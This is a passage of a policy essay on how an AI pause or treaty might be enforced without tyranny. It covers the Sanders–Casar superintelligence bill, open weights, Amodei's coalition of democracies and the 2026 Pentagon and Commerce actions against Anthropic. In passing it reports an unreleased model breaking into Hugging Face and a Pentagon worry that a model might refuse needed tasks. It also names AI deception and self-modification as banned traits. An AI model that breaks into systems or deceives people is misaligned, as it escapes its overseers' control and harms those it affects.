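Belrose went further and claimed that the global government needed to enforce a worldwide ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she regarded as an existential catastrophe comparable to human extinction. She referred readers to the essays by Barnett and Pope instead of arguing for the claim at length.

Those essays support her less than one might expect. Pope's essay is about how AI centralises power, and he thought some pauses would help. Barnett argued that a very long pause would probably need a global police state, though he called this conclusion uncertain. He reasoned that governments can't get rid of tax havens because each haven gains so much from its low taxes, and that a country that broke an AI ban could gain far more, perhaps becoming richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Countries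 that wanted a ban might therefore have to go to war with those that refused to join. Barnett quoted Bostrom's earlier description of a "freedom tag" to show what enforcement might involve once people could run human-level AI at home. The tag would have cameras and microphones, and all citizens would have to wear it around their necks so that officials could send police if they saw anything suspicious.

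Bostrom's 2026 list of things that could go wrong includes a strong control apparatus, built to enforce a pause, that pushes the future in a more totalitarian direction. This is one of many possibilities he lists, along with economic recession and bitter political polarisation. A pause supporter replied that controls on nuclear material and chemical weapons have not put the world under totalitarian rule, and that large data centres are currently no harder to control.

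These views are more compatible than they sound. The pause supporter is talking about the present, while Barnett is talking about what it would take to sustain a pause for more than a few decades. Belrose's claim is therefore much stronger against an indefinite ban than against one that ends after five or ten years. Barnett would accept a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he didn't think the evidence was nearly good enough.

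The comparison with tax havens may also be misleading. Large countries tolerate tax havens because losing some revenue isn't a disaster, and because some of their own richest citizens use them. They might see a country secretly building superintelligence as a threat to their survival. That would make a worldwide ban easier to enforce than Barnett suggests, but it would make war more likely.

### Having the US and China check each other

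Most of the serious treaty proposals would divide control between rivals to prevent tyranny. For example, the MIRI draft uses double approvals, and Plan A has joint American and Chinese audits.

Rivals can be good inspectors. After the US and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy their medium-range missiles, American inspectors spent thirteen years stationed outside a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each side had a strong reason to report cheating by the other. Under an AI treaty, inspection by rivals would be a real obstacle to a secret national project.

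It would do much less for people who fear their own government. Chinese inspectors in Virginia would have no reason to object if a US president used the treaty to take chips away from his critics, and American inspectors would have little reason to protect dissidents in Shanghai. The two rivals might also find that they both benefit from keeping out the other 190 or so countries, which, unlike them, would have no veto.

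Dividing control can also make a pause harder to end. Suppose that in any given year each government has a 50% chance of being willing to lift the pause, independently of the others. The average wait is two years if one government decides alone, four if two must agree in the same year, and 32 if five must agree. Real governments would influence each other, so these waits are only illustrative. But adding members with a veto protects against Ball's authorised project while making Barnett's indefinite ban more likely. A treaty could reduce that risk by requiring agreement to continue the pause, though a single government could then end it by voting no.

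### Asking randomly chosen citizens

Inspectors from a rival state can't speak for the public, so some people have looked for a way to give the public a role. In the magazine *Noema* in September 2026, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed a citizens' assembly. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, who hear from experts, discuss a question over several weekends or longer, and vote on recommendations. The members don't have to win an election or please a party, and their role ends with the assembly, so they are hard to bribe and unlikely to build up power for themselves.

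An assembly would be well suited to judging whether there is the "strong public buy-in" that the Statement on Superintelligence requires. The Future of Life Institute's polling found that 64% of respondents agreed with the statement's position and only 5% supported the status quo. But people often answer polls before they have given the question much thought. An assembly could hear from both Ball and Tegmark before it decided.

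Governments don't have to do what an assembly recommends, though. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion in 2017. The recommendation succeeded because the government called a referendum the next year and accepted the result when the public approved the change. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of 150 citizens on climate change "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others.

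An assembly that could only advise would not stop an enforcing body from abusing its power. A legal right to end the pause or dismiss the head of the inspectorate would make it a much stronger check. It would also need access to the inspectors' secret findings, or it would depend on briefings from the officials it was supposed to control. Such an assembly is hard to imagine in China, so it would probably restrain only one side of a US-Chinese treaty.

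### A US Department of Artificial Intelligence

The bill by Sanders and Casar lets us examine these dangers in a specific proposal. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders presented the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans can't control. To do so, it would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence with a great deal of power over who may build AI.

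The pause would begin at once and apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the MIRI draft's upper limit. It would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would also monitor frontier AI at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

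The libertarian magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that a separate, broader part of the bill bans any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, which the bill defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. These include the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess or fund such a system, or use it even inside a company. Yet the sponsors said in September that current models can automate AI research and hack into computers. By their description, the leading AI companies would be breaking the law as soon as the bill passed.

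Reason objects that this punishes companies for what AI might do later. The bigger problem for freedom is that if every leading company is breaking the law, officials can choose which to prosecute. They could leave a friendly company alone and threaten one that had criticised the president. The threat would be serious because the bill's prison sentences would cover reckless as well as deliberate violations, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

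More precise definitions would leave officials less discretion. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the original bill, which uses the term once without defining it.

The president would be best placed to restrain the department or to misuse it. Presidents choose the heads of cabinet departments, with the Senate's approval, and can dismiss them. If the bill became law before January 2029, Donald Trump would choose the first secretary. In September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he also said "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A president with those views could end the pause early by approving weak rules, then give charters to the companies he preferred. A president who wanted the pause to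 continue could leave some of the department's jobs unfilled. The bill would also set up an advisory board of AI experts, which might embarrass a secretary who ignored it but couldn't overrule the secretary's decisions.

Congress could hold hearings, cut the department's budget or impeach the secretary. Taking away the department's powers would be harder, because the president could veto a repeal and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. So a simple majority could create the department with one president's support and then be unable to abolish it under the next.

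Courts would probably be the best protection. A company refused a charter could sue, and a judge could overturn the decision if the department had acted arbitrarily or gone beyond the law. Since 2024, federal judges have not had to accept an agency's interpretation of an unclear law. Anyone accused of a crime would be entitled to a jury. But a lawsuit can take years, and judges are often reluctant to question the government on national security. They would also have to apply the law as Congress wrote it, and since almost any improvement in AI "could lead to" superintelligence, a judge might have to agree that the department had acted legally.

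Ball doubts such departments more generally. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that interest groups would capture a central AI regulator and use it to protect jobs rather than prevent catastrophes. He cited laws that already block AI mental health services as an example of what to expect. He would rather have private bodies inspect AI companies, with the government licensing and auditing the inspectors, somewhat as it supervises banks. Several competing inspectors would be harder for one president to control than a single department. But if the companies could choose their inspectors and paid them, the inspectors would have a reason to be lenient.

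Some of the bill's dangers would be fairly easy to reduce. Congress could require the department to decide on charters by a deadline, publish its reasons and treat similar companies alike. It could put a bipartisan commission with staggered terms in charge of charters. It could also forbid officials from keeping copies of systems they were supposed to destroy. None of this would do much against a president prepared to ignore the courts, but he would have to break the law openly, and much earlier than if the bill already gave him what he wanted.

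On paper, the bill avoids Ball's authorised project because its ban on superintelligence is permanent. Its threshold is also low enough that the department could not legally license the kind of AI that the plotters in Forethought's scenarios need. Whether that protects anyone from a coup depends on whether the ban covers the armed forces. If it does, nobody in the country could legally have such AI, but if it doesn't, the department would have removed every American competitor to a military project under the president's command.

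## Two alternatives to a pause: spreading AI widely or keeping democracies ahead

A pause can remove the competitors who would otherwise restrain a dangerous project. Some people who fear AI-driven tyranny therefore reject a pause and want more competitors, so that nobody can dominate the rest. Others mainly want democracies to stay ahead of dictatorships.

### Defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is probably the best-known advocate of protecting freedom by spreading technology. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argued that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed, and that companies pursuing profit will not automatically find the right direction. He wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and encryption, an approach he called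 d/acc, short for defensive (or decentralised, or differential) acceleration. A community that can easily defend itself has less need of a powerful protector. Buterin's example is Switzerland, where mountains discourage invaders and local governments keep a lot of power.

Better defences could also reduce the demand for surveillance. If cleaner air and faster vaccines made an engineered virus less deadly, voters would have less reason to let the government watch everyone who might build one.

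Buterin doesn't oppose every slowdown. In a series of online polls, he asked people whether they would rather delay highly advanced AI by ten years or let a single group monopolise it. In all nine cases, which included companies, governments and an international body, most people chose the delay. (People who answer Buterin's polls probably distrust monopolies more than most.)

In January 2025 he described an emergency brake that could cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Chips in large data centres would run only if three international bodies all signed a permission each week. The brake would also switch off AI that hospitals depended on, but because the permission would cover every chip or none, it would avoid much of the favouritism that worries critics of chip licensing.

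Buterin most recently criticised Plan C, which Scott Alexander had discussed and in which laboratories that care about safety would get ahead of less trustworthy ones, push for a worldwide halt and share the benefits later. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his objection that this could create mistrust even among the safety-minded laboratories. He would rather build up defences in many places, give more people access to open-weight models, and split a model's parameters so that no single holder has them all. He would not leave everything to the market, since he also wants international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026).

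### The argument between Baker and Amodei

In August 2026 Gavin Baker, who runs the hedge fund Atreides Management, said on the podcast *All-In* that people he trusted had told him Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense". The rumour led to a public exchange between Baker and Amodei about whether regulation spreads power or concentrates it. *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* (瓦砾村夫, 2026) translates the whole exchange into Chinese.

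Baker wrote that if AI is dangerous, society can either use regulation to concentrate it in a few chosen companies and politicians, or distribute it widely. He saw reasonable arguments for both but preferred distribution. He wanted as many AIs as possible, so that one of them would be more likely to share his values. He expected them to balance one another, and noted that nobody has ever taken over the world. He also cited a recent incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He said the only solution came from an open-source model.

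The newsletter post *taxi driver* reduces the dispute to whether AI is "too dangerous to distribute" or "too dangerous to centralize" and notes that the United States treats guns as both.

Baker's fund had already joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and many other companies in signing *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. The companies argued that competition prevents the gains from AI from concentrating in a few hands, and that relying on a small number of closed models creates single points of failure. They wrote the letter after Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched the best US models at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign (Axios,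 *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026).

Amodei told Baker that he was offering a false choice, because fair institutions can also spread power. He argued that a court protects a vulnerable person much better than a mob does, even if it seems stuffy and elitist. He gave examples of rules that burden leading AI companies more than their challengers. California's AI safety law, SB 53, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic has asked the government to test frontier models more rigorously than weaker ones. Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would slow only the very best models and let everyone else catch up.

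He also argued that AI concentrates power with or without regulation. Developers have found that models improve predictably as they use more compute, a pattern known as scaling laws, so whoever can afford the most compute has an advantage. He wrote that publishing a model's weights helps a little but mostly shifts power to the owners of the most chips, who are roughly the same companies as before. *All Watched Over* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory, notes that AI systems are growing and moving into ever larger data centres, and raises the same worry about who would rule the "country of geniuses in a data center" that Amodei expects.

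### How much open weights would even things out

Amodei is right that a published model doesn't make its users equal. If a company with a million chips and a university with a thousand run the same model, the company can run a thousand times as many copies. But publication removes the company's advantage in quality, which makes a coup much harder. In the crude model given earlier, a developer that runs a fifth of the world's AI can overpower everyone else only if each of its copies is worth more than four of theirs.

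How long the rest of the world must wait for an equally good model therefore matters. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, judging by the length of the software tasks they can complete. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap at about four months, or eight points on its index of AI ability. On 1 September the gap was only five points, which would be about two and a half months at the same rate. But it tends to widen when the leading companies release new models.

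Mozilla calculates that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubled every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months lets the leader handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If task length were a fair measure of strength in a conflict, which it probably isn't, the leader would be well short of the fourfold advantage it needed. Its AI would have to double in strength every 2.2 months to gain that advantage before the rest of the world caught up. This could happen if AI began to speed up its own development, so open weights protect people best when progress is fairly slow. Anyone who wants to rely on them therefore has a reason to support limits on self-improving AI.

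Openness also has to cover the most powerful models. Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, proposes a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. He thinks this would slow the race, presumably because a company would earn less from a model that its rivals could run themselves. But the law wouldn't cover models used only internally, so a company could keep a very powerful model secret and use it to build a better one. Forethought's researchers fear this kind of exclusive access.

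In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) wants a research commons with enough money to compete with the big companies, but doesn't favour openness at all costs. Such a commons would address the shortage of compute more directly. The Decentralization Research Center's *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), which draws on 36 interviews, finds working alternatives in almost every area except chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training, and notes that many of them don't need to match the frontier. That's encouraging for a hospital that wants to control its own AI, but a coup is most likely to come from chip manufacturing or frontier-scale training, where the report found no alternative.

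### The danger of misuse

Spreading AI also spreads its dangerous uses. In a July statement for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that open-weight models can carry a higher risk of misuse because developers can't easily restrict or monitor them, and can't withdraw them after release. He worried most about biology, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending a population against it would take years even in the best case.

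Adding more holders of AI can make a coup harder, because each would-be ruler has to defeat all the others. But it raises the risk of any disaster that a single bad actor could cause. If each holder independently had a 0.1% chance of releasing a deadly virus, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 1% with ten holders and about 63% with a thousand. Real risks depend on who the holders are and how good the defences are, but adding more AIs, as Baker wants, would not offset this danger.

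The companies that signed the July letter admit that modified versions of a published model are hard to trace, but argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. This argument is more convincing for computer security than for biology, because a company can fix its software much faster than a country can vaccinate its people.

The programmer antirez considers open weights the mildest of the risks from AI. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier company while staff are testing a new model, much as the Hugging Face incident did. He may well be right about accidents, but deliberate misuse, such as someone using an open model to start an epidemic, is a separate risk.

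Amodei would allow open-weight models, but he wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release. He writes that the testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to it. Somebody would also need the power to stop developers from publishing models that failed. So unless defences improve a great deal, spreading AI safely may itself require an international agreement with an enforcing body, though that body would need much narrower powers than one enforcing a pause.

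### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei made his fullest case for keeping democracies ahead in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June 2026. He imagines a country with 100 million AI geniuses, which could assign 10 million to military strategy and another 10 million to making drones. He thinks a rival three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War. If AI can also make a dictatorship permanent, it matters a great deal which governments are strongest.

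He therefore wants democracies to form a coalition. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, defend each other against hostile AI, and share the economic benefits. Each country would remain sovereign but would have to reject AI-powered repression. Less democratic countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would join. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the plan as Cold War logic.

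Amodei recognises that a democracy could misuse AI against its own citizens, and proposes several safeguards:

- Autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, would have to respond to courts, legislatures and senior commanders. A court or legal panel might have an off switch.
- Governments could not use fully autonomous weapons at home, and ideally the ban would include the police.
- Congress would stop agencies from buying data about Americans in bulk from private companies.
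- Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have access to AI at least as capable as the government's own.

He adds that companies need checks on their power too, including more separation of powers than businesses normally have.

These are some of the best ideas in the debate about freedom, and several would block routes to a coup that a pause would leave open. But democracies don't have to race to adopt them. For example, Congress could ban armed robots from American streets during a pause, and that might be easier before the army had bought any.

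The coalition itself could provide some protection. A US president who used AI to crush his opponents would still need chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and chips from Taiwan, at least until American factories could replace them. Both governments could threaten to withhold supplies, but they might not, because they rely on American military protection.

In November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", citing his fear of authoritarian states, AI's great benefits, and his belief that developers can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks democracies have time to slow down, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

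### Anthropic's commercial interest

Amodei runs a company that would lose a great deal from a pause. Anthropic filed a draft in June for a stock market flotation, and Karpf writes that the company boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but says that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay the flotation and that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. Chip export controls, for example, hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors as well as the Chinese army.

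Karpf is particularly sceptical of placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. If the evaluators earn much less than the engineers they work beside, many will eventually apply for jobs at those companies. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron, and says bank supervisors are effective only because the government backs them. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, would rather make companies legally liable when their AI hacks someone, and enforce the law strictly enough that they slow down to protect themselves.

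Amodei can answer that he has asked for binding laws, and that the pacing he favours would slow Anthropic while its competitors caught up. His critics have financial interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models and Baker is a technology investor. But a company's self-interest matters more when its plan requires others to trust it. Eran Shir, an Israeli entrepreneur who joined the exchange with Baker, said he would take Amodei's case much more seriously if Anthropic let a public committee of experts and representatives decide what happened to its models.

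### Would a democratic victory protect freedom?

Michael Dickens argues that superintelligence would end democracy no matter what kind of government built it. If he is right, a democratic coalition that won the race would still bring about a dictatorship, and its win would affect only which country the dictator came from.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute raised a different objection to the strategy in October 2024, after Amodei had endorsed an "entente" of democracies that would gain a lead in AI and then offer other countries a share of the benefits. Tegmark called this a delusion because nobody knew how to control AI much smarter than humans. He described the competition as a suicide race, in which everyone loses if anyone reaches the finish, rather than an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. He thought the US and China should each, out of self-interest,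 stop their own companies from building uncontrollable AI, while developing AI tools that people can control.

Dickens considers a superintelligence that obeys its owners, while Tegmark expects one that obeys nobody. A democratic lead would be of little use in either case. The lead would be much more useful if, for some years, AI stayed controllable and too weak to defeat a state, because courts and voters could then restrain the people using it. Chinese citizens have no comparable protection, and the evidence on facial recognition and protests suggests what their government might do with stronger AI.

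In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei hasn't shown how a slightly better model leads to military domination, since factories, energy, alliances and engineers matter too. He also asks why the US would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant. Amodei answers that careful development can make the risks very small. His argument for a lead therefore depends on AI being strong enough to transform warfare but still controllable by its builders. That's possible, but it's a narrower range of outcomes than his comparison with medieval swordsmen suggests.

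### How much time the US lead can buy

A country that is ahead can slow down for about as long as its lead lasts before a rival catches up, unless the rival slows down too. The estimates don't fit together very well:

| Period | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Lag of open models behind closed ones | About 4 months (Epoch AI) or 4.4 months (Mozilla) |
| Chinese lag behind the US, with the help of distillation | Possibly only a few months (Anthropic) |
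| Slowdown that could greatly reduce the risk | One or two years (Amodei) |
| Slowdown needed to make the risk very small | Many years (Lifland) |

Distillation means using one model's outputs to train another. The first two figures are related because Chinese developers currently dominate open-weight AI, according to Axios. But a published model isn't necessarily the best one a country has. Amodei himself warns that the most dangerous Chinese model might be one that developers trained in secret for the army and security services.

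Amodei hopes to lengthen the lead by tightening export controls and stopping large-scale distillation. The US and its allies start ahead in hardware, and Anthropic calls their lead in compute substantial. If China can't match American models without American chips or distillation, a lead of a few months might grow to a year or more. But Amodei also wants to slow only the best models while others catch up, and many of the developers catching up are Chinese. This pacing would therefore use up the lead that export controls are supposed to extend.

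Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks the lead is "nowhere near" long enough. The US pause he called for in December would gain time and show China that the US was serious about negotiating a slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

Amodei's milder measures would gain much less time. Lifland estimates that if companies waited 60 to 90 days before using new models for AI research, AI that fully automates such research would arrive about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive three and a half to five months later. The 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress. These are median results from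 a very uncertain model, but even the longer wait would produce a delay well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for.

Lifland's plan also has a weakness, because China could catch up by stalling if the US lead is four months and the talks last six. A pause might shrink the lead by less than this suggests, because Chinese developers who copy American models would have no new ones to copy. The US could also set a deadline for progress in the talks, though a short one would make the pause look less serious.

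### Whether China would agree

David Sacks says China will not accept the constraints that a US regulator would impose on American companies. Kahn replies that China already has some AI laws, including rules on identifying AI-generated content. Those laws show that Beijing is willing to regulate its companies, but it may still refuse to stop building AI that it could use as a weapon.

There are small signs of cooperation. In September the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. He also thinks limited cooperation against AI-designed biological weapons may be possible, because an epidemic would threaten China too. But both governments can support a hotline without giving anything up, so it is weak evidence that either would allow foreign inspectors into its data centres, let alone halt its best projects.

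Denying China chips could make it more or less willing to accept a treaty. It might accept because it expected to lose the race, or refuse because it thought the treaty would make its inferior position permanent. A US pause would at least test this, though the US would lose some of its lead. If the US kept racing, it would learn little about what China would accept.

Spreading AI widely depends on China as well. As long as Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models, Americans who use them to avoid domination by a few US companies are relying partly on Beijing's permission. If Beijing ordered its companies to stop publishing, people could keep the models they had downloaded, but they would fall further behind unless companies elsewhere published better ones.

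## How governments have used the powers they already hold over AI

A treaty, a coalition of democracies and a testing regime for open models would each give governments power over AI companies. In 2026 the US government used two such powers against Anthropic, under laws Congress had passed to address other dangers. These cases are better evidence than thought experiments of how officials behave once they can restrict an AI company, though they come from one government and mostly concern one company.

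### The contract and the refusal

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, agreed in summer 2024 to use Anthropic's model Claude for classified work. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who criticised the Statement on Superintelligence, told EconTalk (2026) that the contract ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that find, track and kill a target with no human involved. The Trump administration expanded the deal to as much as $200 million in July 2025 and kept both limits. By then the department had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and given it a top secret clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

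That autumn Emil Michael, a newly confirmed under secretary, decided that the department could not accept the limits and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets by itself, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

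On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the company's limits on its use. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, and bar it from working with his department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude on those terms. These threats were inconsistent, because they treated the same company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

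Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation of 3 March was narrower, barring contractors only from using Claude in their work for the department. Michael kept negotiating, and on 4 March he sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

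Meanwhile, the department made a deal with OpenAI. Ball said OpenAI was relying on technical safeguards, such as a model that recognises and refuses requests for mass surveillance, and had not obtained the contractual limits Anthropic wanted.

This tested in practice Forethought's idea that a supplier's terms of service could restrain a would-be dictator. The US government could not rewrite Anthropic's terms on its own, but it could punish the company and buy from others. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A supplier's limits therefore restrain a government only if competing suppliers insist on them too, and companies racing for contracts have a reason not to do so.

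### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. She found that Trump and Hegseth had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government, and had given it no fair chance to respond first.

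The department's whole rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic showed, and the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department is running it. It also cannot see what the military asks the model. Lin also pointed out that officials had spent the spring discussing how to work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage.

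On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one, upholding the exclusion of Claude under a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions at length.

| | Section 3252, the older law | The 2018 law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
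| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Also "manipulate" it |
| Ruling on Anthropic | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The majority held that a supplier needs no bad motive to fall under the 2018 law, which "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, so the department could reasonably fear that a later version would refuse tasks it considered necessary. Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, had similarly argued for the America First Policy Institute that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created by a supplier who reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a fair worry for an army, but it justifies changing supplier, which nobody disputed the department could do. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that Anthropic's replacement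 would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labelled a security threat too.

The courts disagreed about the government's motive as well as about definitions. Lin found that the government had retaliated against speech, while the D.C. majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Still, the company's open refusal of two uses fell under one law but not the other largely because of a few words that Congress had probably not expected anyone to apply to an American AI company. Whoever drafts the national laws behind an AI treaty would also have trouble foreseeing how their wording might be applied.

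For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the switch away from Claude was nearly complete in September. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The case was still open in November.

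The courts protected Anthropic from the worst measure, Hegseth's ban on all business with military contractors, which was in force for less than a month. Anthropic said it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if that ban returned. The narrower ban has stayed in force throughout the litigation. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it in April, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Officials enforcing an AI treaty could nearly always say that national security was at stake, and judges might well defer to them in the same way. A smaller company might have given in before any court ruled.

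### Two models withdrawn by letter

On 2 June, while both cases were going on, Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier AI. It set up a "voluntary framework" for giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement.

Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under its export-control powers. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The law firm Mayer Brown called the step unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones.

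The government did not publish the letter, so outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's description of it (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*). On 26 June officials let some "trusted" US organisations use Mythos 5 again (Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, 2026). They withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*), and the company began restoring access on 1 July.

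Pause advocates can take some encouragement from this. One letter ended all customers' access to two of the world's most advanced models, and nobody had to search a home or read a private message. The letter worked because Anthropic kept control of the models and obeyed. It would not have worked on a published open-weight model. It also stopped people from using existing models, which is easier than stopping a determined developer from training a new one.

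Critics of a pause can draw at least as much support from the episode. Anthropic had no public hearing, and nobody outside could check the government's reasons. US export-control law also exempts such decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court. The government relented once Anthropic added safeguards, which suggests that it had a real security concern. But Anthropic was suing the government at the time, and because the letter was secret, the public had no good way to tell a safety measure from a reprisal.

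### How voluntary testing came to resemble licensing

A company can legally decline when the government invites it to submit a model for voluntary testing, but declining is risky because the company now knows what else the government can do. OpenAI, for example, initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model because the government asked it to. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system.

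Governments normally publish licensing conditions, so that applicants know what to do and can complain if officials treat a competitor better. The administration has not released this framework. Conner lists basic questions that outsiders cannot answer, including which models it covers, who may see it, and whether participating companies may also share their models with other governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

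Before the Commerce letter, writers for the online journal Just Security criticised the June order from opposite directions. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and avoided ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it had most of the parts of a workable system but regretted that it was not mandatory. A published law that applied equally to every developer would largely meet both objections. After the Commerce letter, Anthropic asked for something similar, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)).

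The US therefore already has some of the discretionary control that critics fear from a treaty, and its developers are still racing.

### Patel's warning and the charge of hypocrisy

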